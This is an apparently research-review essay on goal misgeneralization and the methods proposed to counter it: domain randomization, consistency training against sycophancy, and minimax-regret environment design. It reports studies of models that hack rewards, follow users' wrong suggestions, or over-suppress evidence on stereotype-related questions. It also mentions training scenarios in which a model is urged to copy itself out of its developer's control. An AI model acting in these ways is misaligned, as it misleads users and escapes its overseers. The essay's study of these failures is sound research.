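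This effect is surprisingly strong, because the coin was still at the right-hand end in the other 98% of levels, and an agent that ignored it would have collected almost the full reward. But unlike the paper's other experiments, this one tested agents on a kind of level they had seen in training. It shows that a few moved coins can teach an agent to go to a coin wherever it is, but not that the agent would cope with a change it had not seen in training, such as a coin of another colour.

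In a second game, the agent is a mouse in a maze and the reward is a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the mouse later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and increased the region's size in steps from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. To the researchers' surprise, the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

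The two results are consistent if the range of the variation matters more than its frequency. Only a few coins moved, but they could land anywhere, including places where an agent running right would miss them. The cheese moved in every maze, but when its region was small, heading for the upper right corner was still a good way to start. Running right would likewise be a good start in a CoinRun variant with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level, since the agent could look for the coin afterwards. The comparison is loose because the two games differ in other ways.

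### When the right answer is always A

Language models allow a cleaner test, because an experimenter can reorder the options in a question without changing its content. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned 1,266 school math problems into multiple-choice questions with four options. In one version of the training data, the correct answer was always option A. In the other, the same questions had the same options in shuffled order. The researchers trained ten open models on each version by reinforcement learning, with a reward for choosing correctly and for using the right format. Every label in both versions was correct, so a check of label quality would have found nothing wrong.

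The test used 135 new problems with shuffled options. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, solved about 67% of them after training on shuffled data. After training on data where A was always right, it solved about 26%, because it chose A 99% of the time. For Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model from Meta, accuracy was 82% with shuffled data and 31% without. The larger Qwen2.5 models kept solving the problems even when A had always been right in training. Some models therefore avoid the proxy without shuffled data, but Llama's drop in accuracy shows that size alone doesn't guarantee this.

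Several of the models that collapsed could still do the math, which makes their failure a small example of goal misgeneralization. In one problem about juice box prices, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out a difference of $2, which was option D, and then answered A. A language model judge found sound reasoning followed by a wrong choice in 66% of Qwen2.5-3B's test answers. A stricter check, which looked only at the last number in the reasoning, found it in 19%.

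The habit also carried over to other subjects. On 50 non-math questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time on average, compared with 27% after shuffled training. Asked to choose between a career of killing people for money and one of honest work, it picked killing in 84% of 50 samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B.

Mishra and colleagues then trained the affected models for 200 more steps on shuffled questions, which repaired some of them almost completely. But two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the questions about other subjects, and that model still picked killing 70% of the time when it was listed first. With shuffling from the start, that last figure was 4%. Shuffling was much more reliable at preventing the proxy than at removing it, at least with 200 steps of additional training.

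### Training a model to disregard a cue

A test can try every order of the options, but other suspected proxies, such as a user's opinion, are pieces of text that a prompt may or may not contain. Language models often shift their answers towards what the user seems to believe, even on questions of fact, which is known as *sycophancy*. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe it as a failure of invariance. If f is the model and g adds an opinion to a question x, then f(g(x)) should equal f(x). Each answer may look reasonable by itself, so finding the fault requires comparing the two.

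Consistency training uses this comparison to train the model. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tests two forms of it. For example, the clean prompt could be a question about the value of 2 + 2, with the options (A) 5 and (B) 4. The wrapped prompt is the same question with an opinion in front of it: "I like answer A, but what do you think?"

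The first form matches outputs. The model answers the clean prompt, and the researchers save its response, say B. They then fine-tune the model to give exactly that response to the wrapped prompt. The researchers don't have to supply the correct answer, but they also don't check whether B is correct. If the model had chosen A on the clean prompt, A would have become the target.

The second form matches activations, the numbers that the network computes at each layer as it reads. Both prompts end with the same text, which begins after the opinion. For every token (a word or part of a word) in this shared ending, the method takes the activations h that the model computes for the wrapped prompt and the activations h₀ that the original model computed for the clean one. Training then reduces the average of

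‖h − h₀‖²

over all layers and all shared tokens. If this reached zero, the model would read the question exactly as it would have without the opinion. Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues simulated that outcome by copying the clean activations into Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, while it read the wrapped prompt. It then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%.

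In the main experiment, five Google models were trained on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, then tested on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The table gives the percentage of test questions on which each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion.

| Model | Before training | Matching outputs | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
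| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

The Gemma models improved by 9.6 to 15.1 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest of the five, improved by 3.2 points when the researchers matched outputs. That removed a little under a quarter of its remaining sycophantic answers. Its gain from matching activations was within the margin of error. Both forms slightly lowered its accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions, from 90.3% to 89.1% and 87.8%.

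These are modest gains, but other ways of training Gemini did harm. Fine-tuning it on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, cut its MMLU accuracy to 66.4%. When the researchers used DPO to train it to prefer its response to the clean prompt over its response to the wrapped one, it avoided the user's wrong answer only 73.0% of the time. Irpan and colleagues see training on the model's own current answers as a major advantage, because those answers can't fall behind the model's abilities or its developer's guidelines. Both forms of consistency training also made the models more resistant to jailbreaks, and matching outputs had the larger effect.

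Fine-tuning on saved responses has a weakness, which is that the model gets no feedback on what it would itself have written in response to the wrapped prompt. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, have the model answer the wrapped prompt during training. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the clean prompt, scores each token y_t of the answer, and the training penalty is

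δ_t = log p(y_t | wrapped prompt) − log p₀(y_t | clean prompt)

where p is the probability from the model in training and p₀ is the probability from the frozen copy. One of the test questions concerns the effect of inflation on saving, with the words "THE ANSWER IS C" added. Suppose the model starts to argue for C and gives its next word a probability of 0.6. If the copy, which hasn't seen the added words, gives that word a probability of 0.1, then δ is log 6, or about 1.8, and training makes the word less likely. If both give it the same probability, δ is zero. On this question, a model that had trained on saved responses argued its way to C, and one that had trained on its own responses correctly concluded that inflation discourages saving.

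Across three open models, the new method lowered the share of sycophantic answers from 15.4% to 8.1%, while saved responses lowered it to 11.2%. Saved responses also harmed other abilities more, in one case lowering the score on a set of math problems by 28 points. The test questions were new but had the same format as the training questions, so the result is mainly evidence that the models learned to disregard opinions presented in that format.

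Researchers can also choose which part of the network to match. Each layer of a language model has an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes the information at each token separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, the running total passed from layer to layer, which is where Irpan and colleagues matched activations. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared matching at all three places with matching outputs. On one measure of sycophancy, where 0 means that the cue has no effect, matching attention lowered the average for five open models to 0.019, and matching the MLP lowered it to 0.19. Both did substantially better than matching outputs.

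On other problems, matching outputs worked better. When a user rejects every answer for up to 20 turns, Gemma 3 27B starts to write as though distressed. Matching outputs almost eliminated these responses, while all three internal methods made them more common. Gautam and colleagues also found that a list of individually harmless facts about a person could lead the model to answer as that person. They trained it to disregard such facts about Hitler, then tested it on 44 historical and fictional figures. After output matching, it no longer adopted any of their identities. This is encouraging for anyone who can't list every proxy, because the training data varied facts about only one of the 44 figures.

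### What the model is consistent with

Consistency training copies whatever the model does on the clean prompt. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied cases where that behavior is bad, using models they had deliberately trained to have various faults. To make models sycophantic, they used greatest common divisor problems in which the user always proposed the correct answer and the model confirmed it. Checking the answer and agreeing with the user therefore led to the same response every time, just as reaching the coin and running to the right did in CoinRun. When users later proposed wrong answers, the models tended to confirm those too.

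Consistency training then made the sycophancy worse. Matching activations raised the rate of sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average and lowered it in only 2 of 20 runs. Matching outputs raised it by 10.0 points, but those runs varied too much to rule out chance. Irpan and colleagues got different results, which Africa and Mani attribute to how the models answered clean prompts. Irpan's team started with ordinary models, whose clean answers are usually not sycophantic, so copying those answers reinforced good behavior. The deliberately faulty models often gave sycophantic answers even to clean prompts, so the training reinforced their sycophancy.

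A comparison within the study supports this explanation. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in Llama 3.1 base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, but made almost no difference in the instruction-tuned versions. The risk is therefore greatest when developers apply the method before other alignment training, or when that training has left a fault uncorrected.

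The same two methods reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Matching activations lowered it by 55.2 points and matching outputs by 48.5. The researchers suggest that consistency training strengthens behavior that is already similar across cases, such as agreeing with the user, and disrupts behavior that varies from case to case, such as tricks for passing a particular test.

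They also trained models to use a proxy of the kind found in text classifiers, using restaurant reviews in which mentions of ambiance tended to come with a rating of 3 or 4. Five further methods, which have a model choose, revise or grade its own answers, reduced reliance on this cue in only half of the runs. None of these methods varies what the review mentions. If the data never separate ambiance from the rating, a model's answers can be perfectly consistent with each other and still depend on the cue.

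### Cues that are sometimes right

Even a well-behaved model may learn a narrower lesson than its trainers intended. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with four methods. Three of the methods match outputs, activations or attention. The fourth uses reinforcement learning to make the model give a suggested answer about as often when the prompt includes the suggestion as when it doesn't. In training, the suggestion always came before the question.

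All four methods made the models follow wrong suggestions less often, but most worked much less well when the suggestion came after the answer options. To check that later suggestions weren't simply more persuasive, the researchers compared suggestions that the original model had followed about equally often in either place. Even then, matching activations removed 82% of Llama's errors when the suggestion came before the options, but only 17% when it came after. This resembles the maze, where variation within a small region taught the agent little about the rest. Placing the training suggestions at four different positions extended the benefit to the end of the prompt, although for Llama it halved the benefit at the beginning.

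Users are also sometimes right. Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model got wrong on its own and suggested either the correct answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion on more than half of these questions. Afterwards they followed both far less often, and the two declines differed by at most 7 percentage points. The models had learned to give suggestions less weight, but not to distinguish correct suggestions from wrong ones.

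Whether this is a fault is debatable. A model that ignores a bare opinion from someone who is guessing has done what its trainers asked, because that opinion deserves no weight. But a doctor's opinion about a diagnosis is evidence, and ignoring it would make the model's answers worse. Invariance training requires someone to decide in advance that a feature never matters, which isn't true of opinions.

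The researchers tried to teach the distinction by changing the targets, for example by using the correct answer whenever the suggestion was right. The models then lost less of their willingness to follow correct suggestions, but they also resisted wrong ones less. Wang and colleagues (2026), whose experiment Gupta's team describes, got a better result with reinforcement learning. They used suggestions that were correct half the time and rewarded correct answers whether or not the suggestion was right. The models still performed well when the suggestion was right.

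Wang's team varied whether the cue was right and left the model free to use it, whereas consistency training teaches the model to respond as if the cue weren't there. Placing the coin randomly in CoinRun is like the Wang team's method, because the agent isn't penalized for noticing where it is in the level as long as it reaches the coin.

### Features that matter only in combination

The distinction is clearest for a feature that does not determine the label by itself but is still needed to predict it correctly. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, give the example of "not". In natural language inference, models learn to associate negation with contradiction because people often write false hypotheses by negating the premise. But a model still needs to use the word. If the premise says that a sum will grow over time, the hypothesis that it will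 not grow is false only because of "not".

Joshi and colleagues distinguish two properties of a feature. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that changing the feature would change the answer, in examples that have both the feature and the answer. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature would produce the answer, in examples that have neither. The name "Spielberg" in a film review scores low on both, so a model's answer should not depend on it. "Not" has high necessity and low sufficiency, so a model has to read it together with the words around it. Joshi and colleagues argue that many of the proxies that researchers study in language tasks are like "not". *Competency Problems*, by contrast, treats any link between a single word and an answer as a flaw in the data.

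In one of their artificial tasks, for example, the input is a string of ten symbols, and the correct answer is 1 if either the first two symbols match or the string contains a 2, but not both.

| | No 2 in the string | A 2 in the string |
|---|---|---|
| First two symbols match | 1 | 0 |
| First two symbols differ | 0 | 1 |

If all four cells are equally common, the presence of a 2 does not predict the answer by itself, so the usual statistical test would classify it as a harmless feature that varies freely. But a learner that ignored it would be right only half the time. Varying the feature helps training because every cell then contains examples, and the learner can find the real rule. Requiring the same answer with and without the 2 would make that rule impossible to learn.

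Experiments on real text showed the same difference. Joshi and colleagues added "!!" to some sentence pairs as an irrelevant proxy. Their necessary feature was word overlap, the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. Erasing information about the exclamation marks from a trained model's internal representation hardly changed its accuracy. Erasing information about word overlap sharply reduced accuracy on the hardest examples, where the overlap was high but the hypothesis didn't follow from the premise.

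Balancing the data so that the feature no longer predicted the answer also had different effects. It made the exclamation marks much harder to extract from the representation, lowering one measure of extractability from 47.6 to 10.2, but barely changed the same measure for word overlap, which went from 3.5 to 3.6. A feature should remain about as extractable as before if the model needs it to work out something else, so a proxy's presence in a representation is poor evidence that the model misuses it.

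Balancing also didn't make models equally good with and without a necessary feature. A model trained on balanced examples with high word overlap did poorly on examples with low overlap, although overlap had never predicted the answer in its training data. The two groups require different knowledge. Knowing that "whole week" and "entire week" mean the same may be enough for a high-overlap example, while a low-overlap example may require knowing that northern Canada is cold. Training data that varies a necessary feature therefore needs enough examples of each combination for the model to learn what the combination means.

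Alignment training may have taught current language models the wrong kind of invariance. Developers don't want a model to assume that a person did something based on a stereotype about their group. But when a text states plainly that the person did it, the model should say so. *The Wrong Kind of Right* (Deng, Feng et al., 2026) tested this with VETO, a benchmark of 2,032 contrastive pairs. It counted how often a model failed on a question that touched on a stereotype but answered its counterpart correctly. All 25 models did this, at rates between 4.7% and 18.9%, and the human participants never did.

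Deng and colleagues trace the problem to training. In open models, the later layers suppressed the answer the evidence supported, and comparisons with base models suggest that this suppression appears only after instruction training. Safety-related cues in the prompt made the errors much more frequent. The benchmark covers one sensitive topic, and the developers of these models may not have used invariance pairs. Still, we would expect these errors if a model was meant to learn to distrust conclusions that lack evidence but learned to distrust conclusions about certain subjects instead.

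### Broadening alignment training

*Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes applying variation to the decisions that matter most, and illustrates the idea with forks. A network trained on forks with three and five tines will probably recognize one with four, because four falls between the training examples. It may well fail on a fork with two or six tines, which is outside the training range in a respect that matters. It may also fail on an ordinary fork in strange lighting, even though lighting is irrelevant to whether something is a fork.

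Chatbots mostly train on small, everyday tasks. *Broadening the training set for alignment* recommends generating scenarios that cover a much wider range of decisions and circumstances. In some, a user would make a convincing case that the model should copy itself out of its developer's control, or the model would face a strong argument that its real goal differs from the one in its instructions. In another, the model would have a chance to steer the people around it towards a world that nearly everyone would like better. To vary the circumstances, a program would change the setting, the details, the length and the amount of reasoning the model may do before it decides.

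The essay predicts that a small proportion of such scenarios would help, with few drawbacks. The CoinRun result offers some support, since random placement in just one level in fifty helped a lot. The maze result is a reason for caution, because the agents kept their proxy as long as the variation stayed close to the usual case, and nobody knows how different an invented scenario is from a real opportunity to take control. The essay cites encouraging results from varying the wording of prompts, but reports finding no experiments that apply the method directly to alignment in this sense.

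The essay also raises a difficulty that does not arise in CoinRun. A capable model can reason about its own goals, and scenarios that train it to reach a particular conclusion about them may conflict with the rest of its training. In the essay's hypothetical example, developers train a system to seek power ruthlessly and to reason well, and then, as a last step, to conclude that it is a helpful assistant who would never seek power. A strong reasoner would probably decide that it had been mistaken about itself.

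## The case for searching for situations that separate the goals

Random variation helps only if it changes the feature that the agent has learned to follow. The third view is that an algorithm should choose the training situations by searching for those where the agent falls furthest short of what it could have achieved. A mouse that has learned to run to the corner of its maze does badly only when the cheese is elsewhere, so the algorithm will start to pick mazes with the cheese away from the corner. The algorithm needs a reward for reaching the cheese and a measure of the shortfall, but no one has to identify the corner as the proxy beforehand.

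*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) turned this argument into two theorems and tested it in three simulated worlds. Its methods come from *unsupervised environment design*, in which an adversary keeps changing the training levels in response to the agent's weaknesses. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) traces the approach to PAIRED, a 2020 system that trains two agents and a level generator together and rewards the generator when the second agent does better than the first. Researchers had used such methods to make agents more skilful and to train them on less experience. Abdel Sadek's team asked whether they also lead agents to the intended goal.

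### Distinguishing levels

A level θ is one arrangement of an environment, such as a maze with particular walls, a starting point for the mouse and a place for the cheese. The *expected return* of a policy π in that level is the reward it collects on average under a goal R, with later rewards counting for slightly less:

V(π; θ) = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]

Here s and a are the states and actions at each step, and γ is a discount factor just below 1 (0.999 in the experiments). Regret is the gap between this and the best return that any policy could get in the same level:

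G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

If the cheese is worth 1 and lies 20 steps away, the best possible return is 0.999¹⁹, or about 0.98. A mouse that never reaches the cheese gets 0, so its regret is 0.98. If walls cut the cheese off completely, the mouse also gets 0, but its regret is 0 because no policy could have done better.

A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. For example, a maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing because the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese. A level is *distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best return for the intended goal by more than some amount C. Most mazes with the cheese away from the corner are distinguishing, because a mouse could go to the corner and stay there.

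The definition includes "at least one" because a proxy doesn't always determine what an agent will do. If the corner is walled off, every policy scores equally well on the proxy, including one that walks to the cheese and one that avoids it. Training in such a maze penalizes the policy that avoids the cheese but not the one that walks to it.

A *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift* is an increase in the share of distinguishing levels from α in training to β in deployment. The shift is worrying when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. In the original CoinRun experiment, α was 0.

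### What the two theorems prove

The first theorem is about ordinary training, which maximizes average return over a fixed mixture of levels. Real training rarely finds the exact optimum, so the theorem assumes only that training ends at a policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible, with returns between 0 and 1. If α is no larger than ε, training may end at a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls more than βC short on the intended goal.

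The proof constructs such a policy. It pursues the proxy in every level and, in distinguishing levels, does so in a way that loses more than C. By definition, it loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels. It can lose at most 1 in a distinguishing level, and these levels make up a share α of training, so its average training loss is at most α, which is within ε. In deployment, where distinguishing levels make up a share β, its average loss is more than βC.

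For example, suppose that 0.5% of training levels distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, and that training stops once the average return is within 0.01 of the optimum. A policy that scores 1 on ordinary levels and 0 on distinguishing ones has an average return of 0.995 out of 1, which is close enough for training to stop. If 90% of levels in deployment are distinguishing, its average return there is 0.1.

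The second theorem replaces the fixed mixture with an adversary that can choose any mixture of levels. Training now looks for the policy whose regret is lowest when the adversary has done its worst, an objective known as *minimax expected regret*:

min over π of [max over Λ of G(π; Λ)]

where Λ is a mixture of levels. The theorem states that any policy within ε of this optimum is also within ε of the best possible return in deployment. In the example, the adversary would play only the 0.5% of levels that distinguish the goals. The proxy-pursuing policy would get nothing in them, for a regret of 1, which is a hundred times the permitted shortfall.

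The agent can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level, and the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every mixture the adversary could choose, including the deployment mixture.

Nothing in these steps refers to the proxy, so the result holds for every proxy, including ones nobody has thought of. It also holds for any change in the mixture of levels, as long as the adversary could have chosen the new levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a converse, that a policy within ε of optimal under every mixture must be within ε of the minimax optimum. If the adversary finds a mixture whose regret is η below the maximum, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η.

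The first theorem shows only that training may end at a bad policy. Whether it does depends on the learner's inductive bias, which the theorem doesn't model. Comparing the two theorems also somewhat overstates the adversary's advantage, because being within 0.01 of the optimum in the worst case is a far stricter condition than being within 0.01 on average. Ordinary training could give the same assurance about distinguishing levels if it came close enough to the optimum. If those levels make up 0.5% of training, it would have to come within 0.005 × 0.01, or 0.00005, on average. In practice, the adversary helps by making a rare failure common in training, so that an ordinary amount of optimization can correct it.

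The guarantee is also weaker when the agent can't see everything about its level. If two levels look identical but call for opposite actions, any policy will do badly in at least one of them, so some regret is unavoidable. An adversary can concentrate on such levels, and the agent then has no incentive to reduce its regret on other levels once it is below the unavoidable amount. The deployment bound loosens by the difference between the unavoidable regret in the adversary's worst mixture of levels and in the deployment mixture.

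### Why not look for the lowest score?

An adversary that picks the levels where the agent's return is lowest, though apparently simpler, would not favor levels that expose the proxy over impossible ones. An agent pursuing the proxy scores badly in levels that separate the proxy from the intended goal, but every agent scores at least as badly in an impossible level, such as a maze where walls surround the cheese.

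Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in the world where the cheese is usually in the corner. For most training mixtures, about 80% of the levels that the adversary stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner. Agents trained this way performed poorly even in ordinary levels, probably because they rarely received a reward to learn from. Selecting levels by regret avoids this problem because an unsolvable level has zero regret.

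### Three worlds and two ways to search

The three worlds are mazes on a 13-by-13 grid with randomly placed walls, and they resemble the games in which Langosco and colleagues found goal misgeneralization. Each world has one generator whose levels mostly don't separate the goals and another whose levels mostly do.

| World | Intended goal | Proxy | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
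| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

The third world is the least clear-cut, because collecting keys is useful up to a point. A mouse pursuing the proxy takes long detours for keys it won't need. Training mixtures contained between 0.001% and 10% distinguishing levels, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The researchers tested every agent on distinguishing levels alone.

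The baseline was domain randomization over the fixed mixture. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes domain randomization as a special case of environment design in which the designer values every level equally and so chooses among them at random.

The first search method, *prioritized level replay*, stores 4,096 levels. In some rounds it draws new levels from the training mixture and estimates the agent's regret in each. In others it trains the agent on stored levels and updates their regret estimates. It keeps the levels with the highest estimated regret, so the agent can train repeatedly on a rare level where it performs poorly. But it can only store levels that the generator produces.

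The second method, ACCEL, does all of this and also edits the levels it has just used for training. It makes 12 small random changes to each level, estimates the regret of the edited level, and stores that level if the regret is high. In the main experiments, the edits could add or remove walls and move the mouse's starting point, but they couldn't move the cheese or the dish, or change the number of keys and chests. ACCEL could therefore make many variations on a distinguishing level once it had one, but couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

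Both methods need an estimate of regret, which requires knowing how well the best policy would do. Two estimators were tried. The first takes the highest return achieved so far on the level and subtracts the agent's current average return. It requires no special knowledge of the game. The second, an "oracle" estimator, computes the true maximum return by finding the shortest path in the cheese worlds and by comparing 21,600 possible collection orders in Keys and Chests. It stands in for better methods that don't yet exist for complex environments. It uses the best return under the intended goal but no information about the proxy.

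### How rare the distinguishing levels could be

Agents trained with domain randomization misgeneralized in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing, meaning that the intended goal and the proxy called for different behavior. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough. The agents that failed were still capable, since they did well in ordinary levels and scored highly by the proxy in distinguishing ones. Moving the coin in 2% of training levels largely fixed the CoinRun agents, but these thresholds show that the share needed varies between environments.

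The search methods usually succeeded at shares of distinguishing levels where randomization failed. In Cheese in the Corner, both methods produced agents that went for the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some combinations of method and estimator worked with fewer. ACCEL with the oracle estimator was robust in all three worlds at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. Every other combination failed below some share, and replay with the simpler estimator was the least robust overall.

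The difference arises because, in nearly all cases, the adversary selected distinguishing levels much more often than they occurred in the training mixture, which gave the agent many more chances to learn from them. When these levels were extremely rare, the adversary had fewer to choose from and could not raise their proportion as high.

Search required more computation because the agent has to play levels that the adversary may then discard. A training run in the cheese worlds took about 80 minutes with search and 40 with randomization. To test whether longer training could do as much good as search, the researchers extended randomization in Cheese on a Dish from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. With 0.1% distinguishing levels, the agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish. With smaller shares, even the longer training didn't match what most of the search methods achieved in 200 million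 steps.

The 1% threshold in Cheese on a Dish also depends on how prominent the dish is. The agent receives the maze as a stack of grids, such as one for the walls and one for the mouse. The researchers gave the dish six identical grids and the cheese only one, to bias the agent towards the dish. When each had one grid, even randomization was fairly robust at small shares. Adding grids for the dish made randomization considerably worse but hardly affected the search methods. The adversary detected high regret about as often however many grids the dish had, even though the extra grids presumably made the dish easier to learn.

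In a further experiment, the distinguishing levels used for training placed the cheese only within a square region around the corner, while in testing it could be anywhere. Randomization did badly for every size of region. The search methods still found the restricted levels and used them more often, which was sometimes enough to teach the agent to go to distant cheese. Search therefore seems to make better use of narrow variation than randomization does, although it doesn't remove the need for broad variation.

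The successes were also less complete than average scores suggest. The researchers took one maze and moved the cheese through 122 positions, keeping the walls and the mouse's starting point the same. Agents from the stronger methods got the cheese in more of these positions, but some still failed in certain places. By the standard of the second theorem, such an agent has not reached the minimax optimum, since an adversary could choose only the places where it fails.

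### When the estimate of regret is wrong

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the simpler estimator did worse than plain randomization. The estimator measures regret against the highest return that any attempt has achieved, so its estimate is too low when a better result was possible but no attempt has reached it. Suppose a mouse collects all ten keys before it opens the three chests. Its regret is high because a direct route would have brought the rewards sooner. But if no attempt at that level has taken a direct route, the highest return on record is also low, and the estimated regret is close to zero, as it would be for a level the agent has mastered.

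Distinguishing levels have few chests, while ordinary levels have ten, so lucky attempts are less likely in distinguishing levels. The estimate is therefore biased against the levels the search is meant to find. In this world, the adversary selected distinguishing levels no more often than they occurred in the mixture. The bias seems to have hurt ACCEL more than replay because ACCEL also copied the wrong levels.

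*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in mazes where a locked door sometimes blocks the way to the goal. In most randomly generated ones, the agent can walk around the door and ignore the key. Mazes that require the key are rare and hard, so searching for them is much like searching for distinguishing levels. Replay with an estimator based on the best return so far performed extremely poorly there.

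Their alternative uses the agent's critic to look for lost opportunities within an episode. If V(s₀) is the critic's prediction at the start, then, setting discounting aside,

regret ≥ max over t of [reward so far + V(sₜ)] − V(s₀)

provided that the predictions are accurate and chance plays no part in the maze. For example, an agent might start with a prediction of 0.3, pick up the key, which raises the prediction to 0.9, and then wander off without opening the door. The estimate is 0.6, even though that attempt earned nothing. Mead and colleagues average a refined version of this over the episode, and replay with the new estimator did much better in the key mazes than replay with the old ones.

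They also replaced the random level generator with a trained one that builds each maze while the agent explores it. As the grid grew from 13 by 13 to 21 by 21, mazes that required the key became harder to find by random generation, and replay and ACCEL fell well behind the trained generator even with the better estimator. The trained generator takes about four times as long to run.

However, this work measured skill, and its estimator may not work for goals. It relies on the agent's critic, and the CoinRun critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not there was a coin. An estimator based on such a critic would detect no lost opportunity when the agent ran past the coin. The work's estimator also gives a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved, to keep out impossible levels, so it would exclude a level in which a proxy-pursuing agent always ignores the reward.

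A related approach favors levels with high *learnability* instead of using regret. Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate, so it is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. This approach would probably work badly against a firmly established proxy, because a level where the agent never goes to the cheese has p = 0 and thus zero learnability.

Another solution is to compare the agent with other agents, as PAIRED does. If any of them does better in a level, a better result was possible there. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) used this kind of comparison to find flaws in TiZero, a strong football-playing system. In about 90% of the situations its search found, a nominally weaker reference policy did better than TiZero, and in one of them TiZero shot into its own goal. But the comparison reveals a proxy only if the other agents don't share it. A second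 agent with the same training and biases might run to the corner too, and the estimated regret would be zero.

### Reachable levels and correct rewards

Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the argument for search depends partly on being able to train on levels that separate the goals once the adversary has found them. This is easy in a maze and harder in the physical world, although simulators and models that generate whole environments are widening the range of situations available for training.

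The assumption failed in experiments where the training mixture had no distinguishing levels and ACCEL's edits couldn't create any. Replay never encountered one either, so neither search method could help. When ACCEL was allowed to move the cheese to a random place, or to switch which of keys and chests was scarce, it filled its store with distinguishing levels and prevented goal misgeneralization, even though its starting mixture had none. This worked with both estimators.

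Two intermediate versions of ACCEL suggest that copying distinguishing levels matters as well as creating them. In one, the last edit to each level reset the position of the cheese, moving it away from the corner only as often as in the training mixture. This version could create distinguishing levels, but most of its edits to a distinguishing level turned it back into an ordinary one. It did worse than the main version, which could copy distinguishing levels but not create them. The other version mixed the two kinds of edit and performed better than the first but worse than the main version.

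As with domain randomization, somebody still had to decide what could vary, here by making the position of the cheese editable. But a designer can make a hundred features editable without knowing which of them matters, and the adversary will concentrate on the few that raise regret, whereas random variation would be spread over all hundred. If the proxy depends on something that no edit can change, such as the way every maze is drawn, the goals are ambiguous in Friedl and colleagues' sense, and searching harder won't separate them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that other methods might then be necessary, such as having the agent ask an expert in unfamiliar situations.

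The other assumption is that the reward is correct in levels that distinguish the goals. The reward is always correct in the mazes, because reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1 wherever the cheese is. But designers usually write and check rewards with common situations in mind. If a reward is unreliable in rare situations, the adversary may steer training towards the reward's mistakes.

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) have the adversary choose the reward function instead of the level. It picks the one under which the agent does worst, among all those that correlate with the stated reward to a given degree, and the agent trains to do well even under that one. Across five environments, this gave better worst-case results than an earlier method that optimized the stated reward but kept the agent close to a known policy.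 The required degree of correlation is a guess about how wrong the stated reward might be.

Even with a correct reward, searching for high regret may not find the most dangerous failures. Regret measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible outcome, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* argues that harm is better measured against what would have happened without the agent. Suppose that in one situation the best achievable result is 1, the agent gets 0.4, and the result without the agent would have been 0.1. In another, the best is 0.9, the agent again gets 0.4, and the result without it would have been 0.8. Regret is 0.6 in the first situation and 0.5 in the second, so the adversary chooses the first, although the agent makes things worse only in the second. This problem doesn't show up in the mazes, because a mouse that stands still gets 0 and no mouse can do worse.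 The order in which the adversary chooses situations would not matter if training brought regret close to zero everywhere, but actual searches stop well before that.

### Searching with language models

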